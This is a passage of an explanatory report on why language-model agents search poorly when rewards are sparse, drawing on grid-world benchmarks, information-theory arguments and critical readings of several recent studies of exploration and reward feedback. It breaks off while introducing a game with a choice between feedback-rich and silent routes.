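# Why language-model agents struggle to find things when nothing signals progress

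## Tasks that give no score until they are solved

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Many of the tasks people give these agents are searches, such as finding the faulty line in a large program or the one document that answers a question. Some searches give the agent feedback on whether it is getting closer, while others give it a score of zero until it succeeds. Researchers compare the two kinds mostly in small artificial worlds, where they can control exactly what an agent sees and when it scores.

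An agent starts in a nine-by-nine room with a locked door in one wall and a goal square in the room beyond. A key lies in one of the room's 81 cells. The agent begins in the second column of the second row, moves one cell at a time, and sees only its own cell and the eight cells touching it. It has 100 moves to find the key, take it to the door and walk through to the goal. Reaching the goal scores 1. Picking up the key and opening the door score 0, the same as walking in circles. A careful agent can still complete the task, because walking along row two, then row five, then row eight brings every cell of the room into view in 24 moves. The score stays at zero throughout this search, so the agent relies on keeping track of where it has been.

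The task becomes much easier, with the same room and budget, if a display shows after each move how many steps remain to the next thing the agent needs (first the key, then the door, then the goal). If the display starts at 9 and shows 8 after one step east, the agent knows that the key is somewhere to the east without having seen it. Feedback that depends on distance to the goal is called a proximity cue. The agent will reach the key if it keeps any move that lowers the number and reverses any move that raises it, and it needs to remember little more than the last reading.

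### The agent's loop

Both hunts follow the same loop, which Barto describes in *Reinforcement Learning* for learning agents in general. The agent gets a description of its surroundings and picks an action. One time step later, it receives a reward, which is a number, and faces a new situation. In the key hunt, the description (the observation) is the patch of nine cells, the action is a move, and the reward is 0 or 1. The observation and the reward arrive together, but they are different things. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) presents MiniGrid, a library of small grid tasks whose code keeps the two separate. In the sample program from the Farama Foundation, which hosts the documentation, each call that carries out an action returns the observation as one value and the reward as another.

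A language-model agent acts through a harness, the software that supplies the model's observations, memory and tools and carries out its actions. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) built a simple harness for grids of 19 by 21 cells. It prints the map as text, with an R for the robot and a question mark for each unseen cell, adds the last action and its reward, and asks the model for one of four directions. Then it checks the reply, makes the move and prints the new map. In their sample prompt, the reward line shows −0.01 with the remark "No note". The new information is in the map below that line, since a single step can uncover up to five new cells.

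Sandfuchs and colleagues limit the agent to 400 moves, about one per cell. This limit on actions is the interaction budget. Without it, an agent wandering aimlessly would eventually find the key.

Because its moves are limited, the agent must choose whether to use each one to explore or to exploit. Exploring means learning something new, such as what lies in the far corner. Exploiting means using what the agent already knows to gain reward, such as walking to the door when it has the key and can see the door. In the silent hunt, the agent has nothing to exploit until it sees the key, so its early moves are all exploration, and good exploring moves score the same as wasted ones. With the distance display, exploration and exploitation overlap, because a step that lowers the number both makes progress and gathers information.

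A search with no sign of progress has a sparse reward, meaning a score that stays at zero, or does not change, for almost every action. A dense reward changes often enough for the agent to compare one move with the next. Many tasks fall in between. In a task from the grid library MultiGrid, agents walk a hallway of locked rooms and earn a reward for each door they unlock, so each reward follows a stretch of zeros. This report calls such a stretch "reward silence", an informal term meaning that the score gives no sign of progress, though the agent may still observe other things.

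### Missing reward, missing information and false signals

Suppose the agent is looking for a key, checks nine cells, and finds bare floor. The reward is zero, but an agent that remembers the key is not in those cells has fewer left to search. How much this helps depends on how many cells remain.

The usual mathematical model of these tasks, the partially observable Markov decision process, defines reward and observation separately. *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) writes it as ⟨S, A, T, r, γ, O, Ω⟩. S is the set of possible world states, A the set of actions, T the rule that leads from one state to the next, and O the set of possible observations. The reward r(s, a) depends on the true state and the action. A separate function, Ω(s), gives the observation for each state, and several states may produce the same observation. The agent tries to maximise the expected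 value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the silent key hunt, the only nonzero reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so an agent that reaches it at time t gets γᵗ in total and an agent that never reaches it gets 0. The agent still observes nine cells at every step.

Since r and Ω are separate functions, a designer can change either without changing the other. MiniHack's *KeyRoom*, another key-and-door task, pays +1 at the goal. In its dark versions, the agent can see the key only from a neighbouring cell, which makes the key much harder to find but leaves the reward unchanged. A prompt in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead shows the model the entire map, including the key and door, so the model has to plan a route but doesn't have to search. *Formalizing Learning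 from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) takes the separation to its limit with an agent that never sees a reward and has to work out which actions are good from feedback in ordinary language.

Lacking useful observations is worse for an agent than lacking reward. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) point to a bare room in MiniGrid where different positions look identical to the agent. In the middle of a large enough room, the agent sees only floor before and after a step, so it can't tell new ground from old unless it keeps count of its moves. Similarly, an agent that goes back over cells it has already searched gets neither reward nor new information. Part of an environment's apparent lack of signal may therefore come from the agent's failure to record where it has searched.

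A misleading signal is a different problem, because the agent gets plenty of feedback and following it makes things worse. If the display measured straight-line distance through walls, and the goal lay just behind one, the reading would fall until the agent stood against the wall. The real route leads back to the door, and its first steps would all raise the reading. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had this problem with simulated robot arms in *ARM-FM*. They rewarded the robot for intermediate steps, but their first set of rewards led it to grasp an object and leave it in place instead of moving it to its target. A person had to rescale the rewards. Observations can mislead as well. One of the maps that Sandfuchs and colleagues drew has shallow bays off its main corridor, and a bay looks like a way through to a robot with a view five cells wide.

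### DoorKey and KeyCorridor

Two MiniGrid tasks serve as standard tests. In DoorKey, a wall with a locked door divides the grid, separating the agent and the key from the goal. The agent must pick up the key, open the door and then reach the goal. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, it receives a one-line instruction to do this, the direction it is facing, and a view of 7 by 7 cells. Three numbers describe each cell's object type, colour and door state (open, closed or locked). The agent has seven actions, two of which have no use in this task. The other five are turning left, turning right, stepping forward, picking up an object and toggling the door.

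An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. Reaching the goal scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ maximum steps), and running out of steps scores 0. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) sets the maximum at 500, so an agent that reaches the goal at step 50 scores 0.91 and one that reaches it at step 450 scores 0.19. The penalty for slowness appears only in the final score, so it gives the agent no guidance along the way. As Kayal and colleagues spell out, the agent also gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door. DoorKey is part of the MiniGrid library. *BabyAI* (2018), which introduced a language-learning platform built on MiniGrid, describes all of the library's tasks at the time as having sparse rewards and step limits that grow with the grid.

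DoorKey requires little searching on a small grid. The agent's 7-by-7 view can take in much of an 8-by-8 grid, and the key is in the room where the agent starts, so the main difficulty is doing things in the right order. In the largest standard version, which is 16 by 16, more of the grid is out of view.

KeyCorridor is closer to a real search. The agent has to pick up an object, such as a blue ball, that sits behind a locked door. The key is in another room, and the instruction gives no clue which one, according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page. In Creus Castanver and colleagues' description, the agent starts in a corridor, searches the side rooms until it finds the key, then comes back to unlock the right door and goes in. The scoring formula is the same as in DoorKey. The agent scores only when it picks up the object, so finding the key, which is the hard part, adds nothing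 to the score. The task comes in six sizes so that people can start training agents on small rooms and work up.

### Progress within an attempt and progress in training

"Progress" on these tasks can mean two things, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during a single attempt. The agent learns about the room only from its context, the text the model reads, which contains the map so far, past moves and any notes. That knowledge is lost when the attempt ends unless the harness saves it. In training, the agent makes many complete attempts, called rollouts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to reward more likely.

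An agent can train for a long time before it earns any reward. Kayal and colleagues trained a small neural network with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and counted the steps until its first reward. In an empty 16-by-16 room, this took about 15,000 steps on average. In DoorKey on a grid of the same size, it took 1.24 million, with wide variation across five runs. The second DoorKey reward came at 2.28 million steps on average and the third at 3.19 million. These results show how much a required sequence of unrewarded steps can add to the wait. They don't predict how long a language model would need, because the network started with no knowledge of what a key was for, while a language model has been trained on text about keys and doors.

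Monteiro and colleagues compared a trained network with two small language models on the 8-by-8 DoorKey task. The network, trained with PPO for 2 million steps, succeeded in 89 of 100 test attempts. The language models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, were used without further training. When a language model chose every action, the smaller one never succeeded and the larger one succeeded 62 times. The best arrangement in their main comparison let the trained network act, consulted a language model only when the network was uncertain, and succeeded 93 times.

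How much the language model could learn during an attempt depended on what the researchers put in its prompt. The pairing with the smaller model succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts when the prompt held only the current view and a few examples, and in 94 when it also held a record of the attempt so far. With the larger model, the same addition took successes from 92 to 91. Differences this small could easily be luck. The network also queried the language model on at most about 6% of steps, so the comparison is a weak test of what memory in the prompt can do.

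Partial credit given at the end of an attempt can help train an agent, but it can't guide the agent during that attempt. *R³L* (2026) uses three text environments that withhold the score until the end. ALFWorld, a set of household chores, gives a score of 1 or 0. WebShop, a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld, a set of science exercises, give partial credit. WebShop, for example, gives credit for the share of requested product features that the purchase matches. Halfway through an attempt, an agent has no score in any of the three environments, although it still receives text descriptions and error messages. Once the attempt is over, partial credit lets a training algorithm rank a half-finished attempt above an empty one, which a score of 1 or 0 does not.

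In the key hunt, by contrast, an agent with fixed weights can follow the distance reading from the first move if the harness prints it in the prompt, even while the score stays at zero. A training algorithm that uses only the score can't use the reading directly until someone adds it to the reward.

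## What a miss tells a searcher and what a distance cue adds

A key lies in one of 64 cells, each equally likely. A searcher checks one cell at a time, in any order, and learns only whether the key is there. For now, checking a distant cell takes no more effort than checking a near one.

Information theory can measure how much each check helps. Its unit, the bit, is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In general, an answer that had probability p yields log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely answers yield more. Identifying one cell out of 64 takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A searcher allowed to ask questions like "Is the key in the left half?" could find it with six of them, each halving the cells that remain.

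Checking a single cell usually tells the searcher much less, because the answer is almost always no. Lecture notes for *ORIE 4742*, a course on information theory and Bayesian machine learning, describe the same search as a game called "submarine". The first check misses with probability 63/64 and yields log₂(64/63), or about 0.023 bits, when it does. The second miss yields slightly more because fewer cells remain. After 32 misses, the searcher has ruled out half the grid and gained 1 bit in total. After 48 misses, the total is 2 bits. If the 49th check succeeds, it provides the remaining 4 bits.

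### Searching without a cue

A searcher that never repeats a cell needs 32.5 checks on average, since the key is equally likely to be at any of the 64 positions in its search order. A searcher that guesses at random and forgets its guesses has a 1 in 64 chance each time, so it needs 64 checks on average, about twice as many.

No method can average fewer than 32.5 checks. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) surveys searchers that learn about a problem only by trying candidates and reading their scores. It gives the general result, which Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved. If one candidate out of N scores 1 and all the others score 0, the best possible average is (N + 1)/2 checks. Every check before the last returns the same answer, so the searcher never has a reason to change its plan and could list all its checks in advance. If the key is placed at random,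 all lists without repeats are equally good.

The result depends on the searcher knowing nothing beforehand. If keys in this world always lay beside a wall, only the 28 cells around the edge would be worth checking, and the average number of checks would drop to 14.5. A language model has learned many such expectations from its training text, which help when the task resembles that text and waste checks when it doesn't. To measure searching alone, an experimenter has to place the key at random and give no hint.

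### Searching with distance readings

Suppose each check also returns the number of steps from the checked cell to the key, counting horizontal and vertical steps only. Number the columns x from 0 to 7 and the rows y from 0 to 7, and check the two corners at (0, 0) and (7, 0). If the key is at (x, y), the two readings are

a = x + y

b = (7 − x) + y

Subtracting the second reading from the first gives a − b = 2x − 7, so x = (a − b + 7)/2. Adding them gives a + b = 2y + 7, so y = (a + b − 7)/2. For example, if the readings are 7 and 10, the key is in column 2, row 5, and the searcher picks it up on the third check.

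The two corners have to share a side, because the reading from the corner opposite (0, 0) is always 14 − a, which the searcher can work out without checking. *Metric dimension related parameters in graphs* (2021), a survey of this kind of problem, calls it well known that the distances to two neighbouring corners identify every cell of a grid. *Minimal Resolving Sets in Rectangular Grid Graphs* (Huang, 2026) reports that two is also the minimum for any grid at least three cells wide and three high, and that only four pairs of cells work. Those must be the four pairs of neighbouring corners.

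The searcher needs 6 bits to locate the target, more than one distance reading can give. A reading from a corner can take 15 values, from 0 to 14, so it carries at most log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. On average, the first reading gives 3.7 bits and the second gives the remaining 2.3. A first check without readings gives 0.12 bits on average, including the small chance of a hit, so the first distance reading gives about 32 times as much information.

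A much cruder cue still shortens the search considerably. If the 64 cells are in a single row and each miss returns only "higher" or "lower", the searcher can check a cell near the middle, discard the half that can't hold the key, and repeat. This method, binary search, needs at most 7 checks and about 5 on average. In a row of 1,024 cells it needs at most 11, while a searcher without the cue needs 512.5 on average. Doubling the row adds one check to binary search's maximum and roughly doubles the average without the cue.

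A distance cue helps much more when the target has many parts. Take a lock with 20 switches and one correct setting out of 2²⁰, about a million. If the lock only opens or stays shut, the best possible average is about 524,000 attempts. According to *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021), this bound applies to hill climbing, evolutionary algorithms and every other method that works by trial and score. If the lock also shows how many switches are right, the searcher can flip one switch at a time, keep each change that raises the count, and always open the lock within 21 attempts.

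These figures hold only for true readings. A searcher that trusted one false "higher" would discard the half containing the key.

### Adding the cost of walking

An agent in a room can't jump from one corner to another. Suppose it starts in a corner of the 8-by-8 grid and sees only the cell it stands on. A systematic sweep, along one row and back along the next, visits every cell in 63 moves and reaches the key after 31.5 moves on average.

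An agent that follows a distance display east and then north needs at most two moves more than the shortest route, which averages 7 moves. The cue's advantage is smaller when moves are counted instead of checks, because even an agent that knows where the key is has to walk there. The searcher with readings needed 3 checks, compared with 32.5 without them, but it needs an average of up to 9 moves, compared with 31.5.

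Without a cue, the length of a search depends heavily on how the agent moves. The usual low baseline is a random walk, which picks each direction by chance and keeps no record of where it has been. In *Cover Times for Brownian Motion and Random Walks in Two Dimensions*, Dembo, Peres and colleagues proved that on an n-by-n grid whose edges wrap around, a random walk takes about 4n²(ln n)²/π moves to visit every cell when n is large. For a 100-by-100 grid, the formula gives about 270,000 moves, while a sweep that visits each cell once takes 9,999. The formula is exact only in the limit of large n, so 270,000 is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

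A random walk is slow because it keeps revisiting cells it has just left, and the last few unvisited cells may be far away. A walk that avoids its own path is much faster. *How fast does a random walk cover a torus?* (2017), which simulated ordinary random walks on wrapped grids, calls the difference in speed "dramatic".

A sweep requires an open room. In a maze with an unknown layout, the standard method is depth-first search. The agent takes any exit it has not yet tried. When it reaches a dead end or a room it has seen before, it goes back the way it came and tries the next exit. It tries every exit from a room before leaving for good, so it crosses each link between rooms at most twice, once going out and once coming back. A maze of 64 rooms with no loops has 63 links, so the agent sees all of it within 126 moves. To do this, it must recognise rooms it has visited, remember which exits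 it has tried, and know the way back, all of which an ordinary program does with a short list.

### Judging an agent against a simple algorithm

Searching is harder for everyone without a distance cue, so a low score on a silent task doesn't by itself show that an agent explores badly. In the 64-cell example, with no walking and 20 checks allowed, the best possible searcher finds the key 31% of the time (20/64) without readings and 100% of the time with them. An agent that succeeds in 28% of silent attempts and 70% of attempts with readings has a much lower silent score. But its larger fault is in using the cue, because it is only about 3 points below the best possible score without readings and 30 points below with them.

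A fair test measures the gap between the agent and a simple algorithm that gets the same feedback and the same limit on moves. It would be unfair to compare an agent that sees one cell at a time and has limited moves with a route planner that has the whole map, or with a sweep that has unlimited moves.

The budget also determines whether the test can detect forgetting. With 20 checks, a searcher that forgets every guess succeeds 27% of the time, against 31% for one with perfect memory, and an experimenter would need well over a thousand attempts with each to tell them apart reliably. With 64 checks, the forgetful searcher succeeds 64% of the time and the other always succeeds, so a few dozen attempts with each are enough. A short budget can make a forgetful searcher look nearly as good as one with perfect memory, because the search ends before many checks have been repeated.

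### Splitting the missing reward

Comparing scores has a further weakness when a task offers several rewards. An agent can miss reward because it never found it, or because it found it and didn't go back for it. Grams, Betz and Bartelt (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, proposed a way to separate the two. It uses three quantities:

- R_max, the best return anyone could get in the environment
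- R_exploit, the best return available using only what the agent has already found
- R_LLM, the return the agent actually got

The exploration gap is R_max − R_exploit, and the exploitation gap is R_exploit − R_LLM. Together they equal everything the agent missed, R_max − R_LLM. An ordinary program computes R_exploit by searching the agent's record for the best route, so how well the agent uses what it knows doesn't affect R_exploit.

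Suppose a set of rooms holds balls worth 10, 8, 7, 4 and 3 points, and an agent can reach all of them but collect at most three. The best possible score is 25. Over several attempts the agent has found every ball except the 10, so the best it could now score is 8 + 7 + 4 = 19. On its last attempt it collects the 8 and the 3 and scores 11. Its exploration gap is 25 − 19 = 6 and its exploitation gap is 19 − 11 = 8. A second agent that had found all five balls and also scored 11 would have an exploration gap of 0 and an exploitation gap of 14, so only the first agent needed to search more.

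The split is less useful when there is a single reward. In the silent key hunt, an agent that has checked 60 of the 64 cells without finding the key has an exploration gap of 1, and so does an agent that has checked 4. Their gaps differ only when averaged over many random placements of the key, where the average equals the share of cells left unchecked. For a single attempt, it is therefore better to measure coverage, the share of places the agent has visited.

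Grams and colleagues tested eleven language models in grids of 4 by 4, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 connected rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points. Each model had 20 attempts per grid, always starting in the same room. The prompt included a full record of the model's past attempts and an instruction to gather information that might help it earn more reward. An attempt ended when the model had collected three balls or used up its door crossings, which were just enough to reach the furthest room. Because the balls gave frequent rewards, the experiment tested exploration, but not under conditions where nothing signals progress.

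The table shows eight of the twelve searchers, with results averaged over the three grid sizes. The gaps are shares of the best possible return on the last attempt. Coverage is for all 20 attempts together.

| Searcher | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.27 | 0.23 | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
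| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.30 | 67% |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| o1-mini | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |
| Random walk | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |

Only o1-mini and Mistral Large visited more rooms than the random walk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed less reward in total than o1-mini, so a ranking by score would have put it ahead, even though it saw far fewer rooms. o1-mini's larger exploitation gap isn't necessarily a fault, because a model asked to gather information may give up reward to do so.

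Grams and colleagues also found that most models covered a smaller share of the larger grids, and took this as a sign that the models struggle to plan long explorations. The random walk's results suggest that much of the drop occurred because larger grids are harder for any searcher. Between the smallest and largest grids, o1-mini's coverage fell from 93% to 76%, but the random walk's fell from 79% to 56%, so the model's lead grew. GPT-4o trailed the random walk by 18 points on the smallest grid and by 17 on the largest. The experiment didn't include a systematic searcher, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

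These results cover models from 2023 and 2024, with only five runs per grid for the commercial ones, and don't show how the models of 2026 explore. Even for the older models, the results depended on the wording of the prompt. When Grams and colleagues told the models to ignore the task and just visit new places, GPT-4o's coverage of the largest grid rose from 39% to 81%, well above the random walk's 56%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 55% to 87%, and its exploration gap fell from 0.29 to zero. Both models could search much more widely than they did when the prompt also mentioned reward. Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models, improved only from 26% to 35%.

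## The same task with and without regular feedback

An experimenter could measure how much a missing signal hurts a language-model agent's performance by running the key hunt twice with the same model, room and interaction budget, once with the distance display and once without it. A search of preprints found no 2026 study that does this with current models. The closest experiments either change something else along with the signal or use a signal other than a distance reading.

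### A reward for getting closer

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing the same task with and without regular feedback. It uses Mistral-Nemo-12b, a 12-billion-parameter model, and SmartPlay, a collection of text games for testing agents. In one of these games, Messenger, the agent has ten moves to pick up a message and carry it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. The text uses synonyms, such as "classified report" for the message, so the agent also has to work out which object is which.

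In the ordinary game, picking up the message scores 1, delivering it scores 1, and most moves score nothing. Wong and colleagues added 0.5 for each step towards the message, or towards the goal once the agent was carrying the message. They also raised the pickup reward from 1 to 10 and the delivery reward from 1 to 50. Adding rewards for partial progress is called reward shaping, and researchers mostly use it in training. Here the model's weights stayed fixed, but the harness listed every past reward in the prompt, so the model could read the new numbers as it played.

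The study tested four versions of the agent and a policy that moved at random. The base agent chose each move from the prompt alone. "Reflection" added the model's own comments on its recent moves, and "Oracle" added rules of thumb that the model revised between episodes. "Planner" had the model simulate up to three moves ahead and take the move with the highest expected reward.

| Agent | Pickups, ordinary rewards | Deliveries, ordinary rewards | Pickups, shaped rewards | Deliveries, shaped rewards |
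|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.0% | 7.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| Reflection | 2.0% | 2.0% | 16.5% | 6.5% |
| Reflection + Oracle | 5.1% | 5.1% | 16.4% | 1.8% |
| Reflection + Planner | 7.8% | 7.8% | 27.5% | 5.5% |
| Random moves | 5.0% | 5.0% | 19.0% | 3.0% |

Wong and colleagues concluded that shaping increased pickups for every method but did not improve deliveries. The first half of that conclusion is doubtful, because pickups rose by 14 points even for the random policy, which doesn't use rewards. They rose by 14.5 points for the base agent, so something other than the model's response to the reward must account for nearly all of that rise.

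The most likely cause is a change in how the researchers counted pickups. With ordinary rewards, pickups equal deliveries in all five rows, and in five more rows from a version without synonyms. But an agent with ten moves should sometimes pick up the message and then run out of time or hit the enemy. With shaped rewards, the base agent picked up the message in 21.5% of episodes and delivered it in only 4.0%. It is hard to believe that every pickup led to a delivery under the ordinary rewards, even for an agent moving at random.

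The paper doesn't explain how pickups were counted, but the researchers may have used the reward record. In the ordinary game, a pickup and a delivery both earn a reward of 1, so this method could confuse them, while rewards of 10 and 50 are easy to tell apart. Whatever the cause, the 7.0% and the 21.5% probably don't measure the same thing.

Comparing agents under the same rewards is safer. The base agent's percentages come in steps of half a point, which implies about 200 episodes. If so, with shaped rewards the base agent made about 43 pickups and the random policy about 38, a difference that could easily be luck. The fall in the base agent's deliveries, from about 14 to about 8, could also be luck. The random policy's deliveries ranged from 2% to 5% across four versions of the game, even though none of the changes between versions could have affected a random policy.

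One agent seems to have used the distance reward. With that reward and no synonyms, Reflection + Planner picked up the message in 47.0% of episodes, compared with 12.0% for the random policy. The gap is too large to be luck, and a change in counting can't explain it because both agents played under the same conditions. Reflection + Planner compares imagined rewards three moves ahead, which can't help it choose when every move scores zero. The distance reward adds half a point per step, so some moves score higher than others. But there is no comparable count of pickups under the ordinary rewards, so we can't tell how much of the 47% came from the distance reward. The same agent delivered the message in 8.5% of episodes with the distance reward and 9.5% without it.

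Even with clean counts, Messenger would be a poor stand-in for the search for a hidden key, because the agent can already see where things are. In one episode the model wrote that the message was "located three steps southwest". The added reward mostly repeated information from the agent's observation, although it could also confirm which object was the message.

### Legal moves in the Tower of Hanoi

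Wong and colleagues also changed the rewards in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with no hidden information in which the player moves a stack of disks between three rods, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The ordinary game pays 100 for finishing, 0 for a legal move and −1 for an illegal one. The shaped version paid 1 for a legal move and −2 for an illegal one. These per-move rewards don't measure progress, since an agent could earn a point every turn by moving one disk back and forth. In a separate version, the researchers kept the ordinary rewards and listed the legal moves in the prompt.

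The list helped much more than the shaped rewards. With three disks, 79.4% of the base agent's moves were illegal under the ordinary rewards, 79.0% under the shaped rewards and 56.3% with the list. Almost no agent finished the three-disk puzzle in any version. With two disks, the base agent finished 2% of episodes under the ordinary rewards, 16% under the shaped rewards and 44% with the list. Combining the list with the shaped rewards also gave 44%.

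The random policy again shows how much these figures can vary. It reads neither rewards nor lists, yet it finished the two-disk puzzle in 32%, 34%, 56% and 42% of episodes across the four versions. The 14-point gain from shaping is therefore weak evidence, but the 42-point gain from the list is larger than any difference between the random policy's scores. The share of illegal moves is a steadier measure because each episode contains many moves. With two disks, it fell from 72.0% to 50.1% with the list but only to 71.6% with shaping.

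The ordinary game already gave −1 for an illegal move, so a larger penalty gave the agent little new information. The penalty also came after the mistake, when the list would have been available before the move. Wong and colleagues concluded that the model's main problem was a poor grasp of the rules rather than a shortage of feedback. The base agent's 2% success rate on two disks, far below the random policy's 32%, supports their conclusion.

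### Whether models act on the rewards they read

Adding rewards to a prompt can help only if the model acts on them. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this by showing them records of earlier attempts at a task, each followed by its score. They then kept the attempts the same but flipped the scores in one version, so that the best attempt appeared to be the worst. In others they used random scores or removed them.

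On two sets of programming exercises and on ScienceWorld, a text environment of science tasks, Qwen-3.5-9B improved over repeated attempts by nearly the same amount in every version. Even with flipped scores, it did better than it did with no record of earlier attempts. Kwon and colleagues then gave six models a fixed set of five earlier attempts per programming task. True scores led to better results than random scores, flipped scores and no record at all in only 14 of 360 combinations of task and model. In another 133, the record helped, but true scores didn't do better than both random and flipped scores. In the remaining 213, the record didn't help. Ties counted as no advantage, so 14 may understate the effect on tasks where most results are the same.

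The scores affected what the models wrote, but less than the earlier attempts themselves did. When Qwen-3.5-9B was shown ten earlier programs without scores, 34.3% of its new programs matched one of them, compared with 16.3% when it was shown none. With true scores the figure was 30.5%, and marking every earlier program as a failure lowered it only to about 27%. In a search where nothing signals progress, the record fills up with attempts that scored zero, and a model may repeat them more often because they are there.

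*Reward Is Enough* (2025), an earlier study, found evidence for the opposite conclusion. It tested a similar method on creative writing and other tasks, and performance dropped when the reward was absent. Asking the model for a different answer each time without giving it scores worked much worse than the full method. The tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since a model can often evaluate a short program itself but can't determine how a grader will score a story. Kwon and colleagues also tested only small and mid-sized models, up to GPT-5-mini.

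### Taking away text feedback

Two 2026 studies removed feedback from stronger models in tasks that use pictures as well as text. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had models play Atari video games. Their harness normally adds a line of text when the score changes or the player loses a life. In four games, they compared play with and without these lines, using ten 30-second runs for each setting.

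Removing the lines made no significant difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the bat-and-ball game Breakout, for example, it averaged 4.5 points with them and 4.7 without. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 2.3 to 1.5 in Breakout and from −9.0 to −11.8 in Fishing Derby, with no clear change in the other two games. In Breakout, a player who loses the ball has to press start to serve another. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so after reading that a new life had begun, but without that line it sometimes waited for a ball instead of pressing start. The text helped it as an observation, by describing the state of the game.

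In Fu and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro could still get information about rewards in other ways, so its result doesn't show how it would cope without any. The screen stayed visible, and the harness still showed the model clips of earlier moments when the score had changed. Fu and colleagues had also chosen games that a person can learn from a 30-second clip and avoided games with sparse feedback.

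Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisGym*, used tasks in which the model gets a score of success or failure only when the attempt ends. After each action, the harness normally reports what happened, such as a collision with a wall. The researchers removed these reports from two kinds of maze, a sliding-block puzzle, and a matchstick puzzle, and left the pictures unchanged. Average success fell for all four models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both versions gave the score only at the end, so the models did worse because they had lost information about their own moves.

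In another test, Wang and colleagues showed models a picture of the solved puzzle at the start. The picture sometimes helped a great deal, but models sometimes did worse with it than without it because they misjudged whether they had already reached the goal.

### Telling the agent where the reward is

Another way to change the signal is to tell the agent where the reward is. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) did this in *Foundation Models as World Models*, using an empty grid of 5 by 5 cells. The agent started in the bottom-left corner and had 50 moves to reach the one cell with a reward. In the first version, the reward was always in the top-right corner and the prompt gave its location. In the second, the reward was in a random cell and the prompt didn't give its location. The prompt listed every move the agent had made and where each one had led.

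The table gives the share of 100 episodes in which each model found the reward. When the location was hidden, the result depended on whether the model was prompted only to choose a move, to plan first, or to use its memory to plan where to go.

| Model | Location given | Hidden, move only | Hidden, plan first | Hidden, plan from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Gemma 7B | 0% | 14% | 27% | 27% |
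| GPT-3.5 | 95–100% | 43% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 100% | 68% | 27% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 99–100% | 70% | 84% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 100% | 68% | 86% | 86% |

A systematic sweep visits all 25 cells in 24 moves, less than half the budget, so a score of 100% is possible in both versions, even with the location missing. Gemini 1.5 had the best results, at 86%, but still missed cells that a sweep would have reached. Sasso and colleagues found that the language models tended to get stuck in one part of the grid, while a small network they trained for the task learned to search all of it.

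The comparison is flawed because the reward's location was both known and fixed in one condition, and both hidden and random in the other. The Gemma models got stuck in the first row or column and never reached the top-right corner, so they scored zero when the reward was there, even though they knew its location. Their scores rose when the reward was placed at random, because it was sometimes in their path. The fixed corner may have inflated the larger models' scores too, since an agent that tends to move up and right would reach it without using the location.

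These models date from 2023 and 2024. Sandfuchs and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models on their three text maps. In one task, the map showed where a goal was and the agent had to reach it. In the other, there was no goal and the agent had to uncover the whole map.

On the easiest map, Llama 3.3 70B reached the visible goal in every attempt when its prompt contained no worked examples. Without a goal, it uncovered 34.9% of the map, while random moves uncovered 53.7%. Gemma 3 27B also reached the goal every time, and uncovered 40.0% of the map without one. Models that did worse than random moves tended to go up and right until they got stuck in a corner, then repeat the same moves dozens of times. This tendency was strongest when there was no goal.

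GPT-5 reached the goal in every attempt on all three maps. It uncovered the two easier maps completely and 89.2% of the hardest. With five worked examples in the prompt, it uncovered all of the hardest map.

A visible goal didn't always help. On the middle map, GPT-5-mini uncovered 99.0% of the cells when it had no goal, but never reached the goal when it could see one. Sandfuchs and colleagues observed that models tended to commit early to a straight line, which is a poor plan on a map whose only route bends around two obstacles. Because one task measures arrivals and the other measures coverage, the results can't give a single figure for how much knowing the goal's location helps.

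### A choice between steady keys and a silent machine

In the experiments above, the researchers decided how much feedback the agent got. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes a game in which the agent can choose between a route with regular feedback and one without. The agent has to open a set of locked doors. Examining a door takes one action, and the door drops a shard and a key to a random door. The shards come in two, three or four types, and the key may duplicate one the agent already has. Opening a door with its key takes another action. After every turn, the game reports how many doors are open.

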